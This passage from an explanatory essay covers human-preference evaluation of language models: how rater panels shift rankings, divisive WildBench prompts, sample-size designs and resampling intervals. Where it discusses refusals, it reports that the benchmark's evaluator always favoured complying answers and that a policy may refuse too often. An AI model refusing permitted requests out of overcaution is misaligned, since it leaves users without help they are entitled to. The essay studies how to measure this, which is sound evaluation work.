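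The ranking then changes only if the shift is larger than the gap between two models. In MultiPref, changing panels moved the models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimated a 38% chance that the two models 0.8 points apart would swap places, but they did not.

Jha then calculates how the same shifts would affect a longer ranking. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, which gives each of the nine neighbouring pairs about a 19.5% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap is then $1 - 0.805^9$, or about 0.86. For 20 models it is 0.9997.

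These are extrapolations, because Jha had no ranking of ten models to test. The formula also has little support from the match Jha cites between two 28% figures, because they measure different things. One is the formula's chance of a changed ranking for six evenly spaced models, and the other is how often the ranking changed when the real MultiPref items were resampled. The real models were not evenly spaced, and the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. The formula also assumes that models shift independently. If one panel likes long answers, all the wordy models will probably rise together and swap less. But models on large public leaderboards are often closer together than 2.2 points, which makes swaps more likely. The 0.86 is best read as a warning that results from six well-separated models are a poor guide to a crowded ranking.

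A larger study did find that rankings changed with the raters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

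Chance explains some of these shifts, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the demographic samples were of similar size, so chance alone should not make age stand out. A bigger problem is that participants chose their own topics. Older and younger people may have judged the models differently because they asked for different things. To show whether their tastes differ, both groups would have to judge the same conversations. The researchers also work for Prolific, which recruits raters for studies and so benefits if developers think the choice of raters matters.

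In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), by contrast, most groups of raters ranked models in almost the same order as the whole sample did, although agreement on single items was low. Right-leaning raters were an exception. The rankings match partly because each group's votes also count towards the overall ranking.

A stable ranking does not make each label reliable. If a reward model trains on a pair whose winner depends on the panel, averaging does not correct that label. The same problem arises when a developer checks an AI evaluator against human verdicts. The three open models that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than with the experts. In Jha's planned main analysis, the differences were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three could be zero. The effect is therefore uncertain, but anyone who claims that an evaluator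 "agrees with humans" should at least specify which group of humans they mean.

### Prompts on which no answer can please everyone

Raters disagree on some test prompts whatever the answer, but AI evaluators usually pick a winner. Zhang and colleagues looked for such prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI evaluator scores answers to prompts from real chatbot conversations.

They ran their five-class reward model on answers from the benchmark's top five models and, for each answer, multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. They averaged these products for each prompt to measure how divisive it was, then read the 50 most divisive prompts, which make up 5% of the benchmark.

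In 21 of the 50 cases (42%), one model complied and the other refused, and the benchmark's evaluator preferred the complying answer every time. Another 8 (16%) involved an underspecified task. In six of these, one model responded with a clarifying question, and the evaluator preferred the other model's answer in five.

These counts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The reward model detects contested pairs poorly, and no panel of raters judged the 50 prompts, so some may divide people less than predicted. At least 21 of the 50 fit neither description. Reading 50 randomly chosen prompts in the same way would show how much the ranking helped to find disputes.

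Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability, so that policies with a consistent rule for refusing don't lose points. Removing them can also affect rankings. Losing all 21 disputes over refusal lowers a policy's score by about 2 percentage points over the roughly 1,000 prompts, as much as the gap between adjacent models in Jha's hypothetical ranking of ten models.

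But a benchmark without these prompts can't show whether a policy refuses too often or too rarely. A policy that refuses every disputed request could get the same score as one that complies with all of them, although users would notice the difference. Removing the prompts also makes agreement on the remaining test look higher, just as dropping contested items does in training data. And because the detector is weak, it would remove some prompts that raters hardly disagree on and leave in many that divide them.

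Reporting results on the divisive prompts separately avoids most of these problems. The main score then covers prompts with broadly accepted standards, and a second set of results shows how the policy responds to the rest. Removing the divisive prompts makes more sense if a benchmark can report only one number, but its developers should still publish the removed prompts so that others can test them.

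### A plan for the test

The most important change is to recruit raters who took no part in training and to use new prompts. A few of the original raters should judge the same answers. If the policy wins 60% of comparisons with them and 52% with the new raters, some of its success is specific to the people who trained it. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses a similar split to test models that predict people's judgements. Each person appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, while the posts they judge may appear in all three, which separates the effect of new people from that of new material.

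New raters who receive the original instructions can show whether other people can apply the criteria and still find fewer errors in the trained model's answers. To learn whether people like the answers, researchers can ask a second group of new raters to judge them without those instructions. In a study like that of Wu and colleagues, the second group should also judge without the reference answer, because it would show them what background information an answer should include.

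The developer should compare the trained model with systems that users might realistically choose instead. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people and AI evaluators agreed less when the comparison included only the best systems and more when it included the most distinct ones. Comparing the model with a weak system can therefore make a test look more reliable than it would be with a realistic alternative.

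The number of raters can matter more than the number of judgements they give. The next table assumes that two policies are equally good on average, that a typical rater's chance of preferring the new policy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that individual raters' leanings vary by 10 points.

| 1,500 judgements, spread over | Margin of error of the win rate |
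|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 5 raters each, 15 people in all | ±6.2 points |
| 300 prompts, 5 raters each, 100 people in all | ±4.0 points |
| 1,500 prompts, 1 rater each, 100 people in all | ±3.2 points |
| any of these, if every judgement is wrongly treated as independent | ±2.5 points |

With 15 people, their individual leanings contribute about 5 points, and adding prompts would not reduce that. The third design gives the most precise average but can't show which prompts people disagree on, so the second is better when disagreement is part of the question. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech systems in Indian languages, found that rankings usually became stable with 100 to 200 raters. The rankings stabilised before the scores did, so small gaps between neighbouring systems remained doubtful.

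Questions about a single criterion need more judgements than questions about the overall winner because raters declare more ties. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, raters declared a tie in 10% of judgements on the overall winner and 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. At that rate, only about 350 of 1,000 judgements on trust, ethics and safety would favour one model over the other.

**Intervals for raters and items.** When every rater has judged every item, a developer can calculate a realistic margin of error by resampling:

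1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw raters in the same way.
3. Recalculate the win rate from the judgements those raters gave on those items.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* shows that step 2 can overstate significance if it draws a fresh set of raters for each item, as if nobody had judged more than one. With 5,000 judgements from the DICES safety data, the p-value for a difference in accuracy between two simulated models was 0.019 with fresh raters for each item and 0.045 when the same raters were followed across items. In the toxicity data, the same people judged all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of judgements needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

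If each rater has seen only some of the items, a mixed model can serve the same purpose. Ali and colleagues used one that estimates a separate adjustment for each participant and each context, along with the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

Results by rater group are useful only if the groups are large enough. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, models scored much the same across the large middle age groups. GPT-4o led among the youngest and oldest raters, but those groups supplied only 192 and 97 evaluations, and the paper warns that such shifts may be due to chance. With 97 comparisons and no ties, a win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues deal with small groups by estimating one score per model plus an adjustment for each group, and pulling poorly supported adjustments towards zero. The developer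 should choose the groups before seeing the results, since at least one of 20 groups will probably look unusual by chance.

Reporting results by level of agreement carries a similar risk. Five raters who choose at random would split 5-0 or 4-1 on 37.5% of pairs, and a developer who sorts pairs by those votes would label them "agreed". It is safer to sort with one set of raters and calculate the win rate with another. The developer should also decide in advance how to count ties and split panels. Jha tried five rules for this on MultiPref, and one of them moved four of the six models, while switching from crowdworkers to experts moved none.

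The developer needs a written policy for contested prompts before the test begins. The policy might require the model to ask for clarification when a request has several likely meanings and to refuse a given class of risky requests, but let it choose between a short and a long answer. Raters can then judge whether each answer followed the rule. They are more likely to agree on that than on whether the rule is right. They should also say whether they were satisfied with the answer. If the model refuses as intended 95% of the time but 40% of raters wanted an answer, the developer has successfully trained the model to follow the rule but still has to decide whether to keep it.
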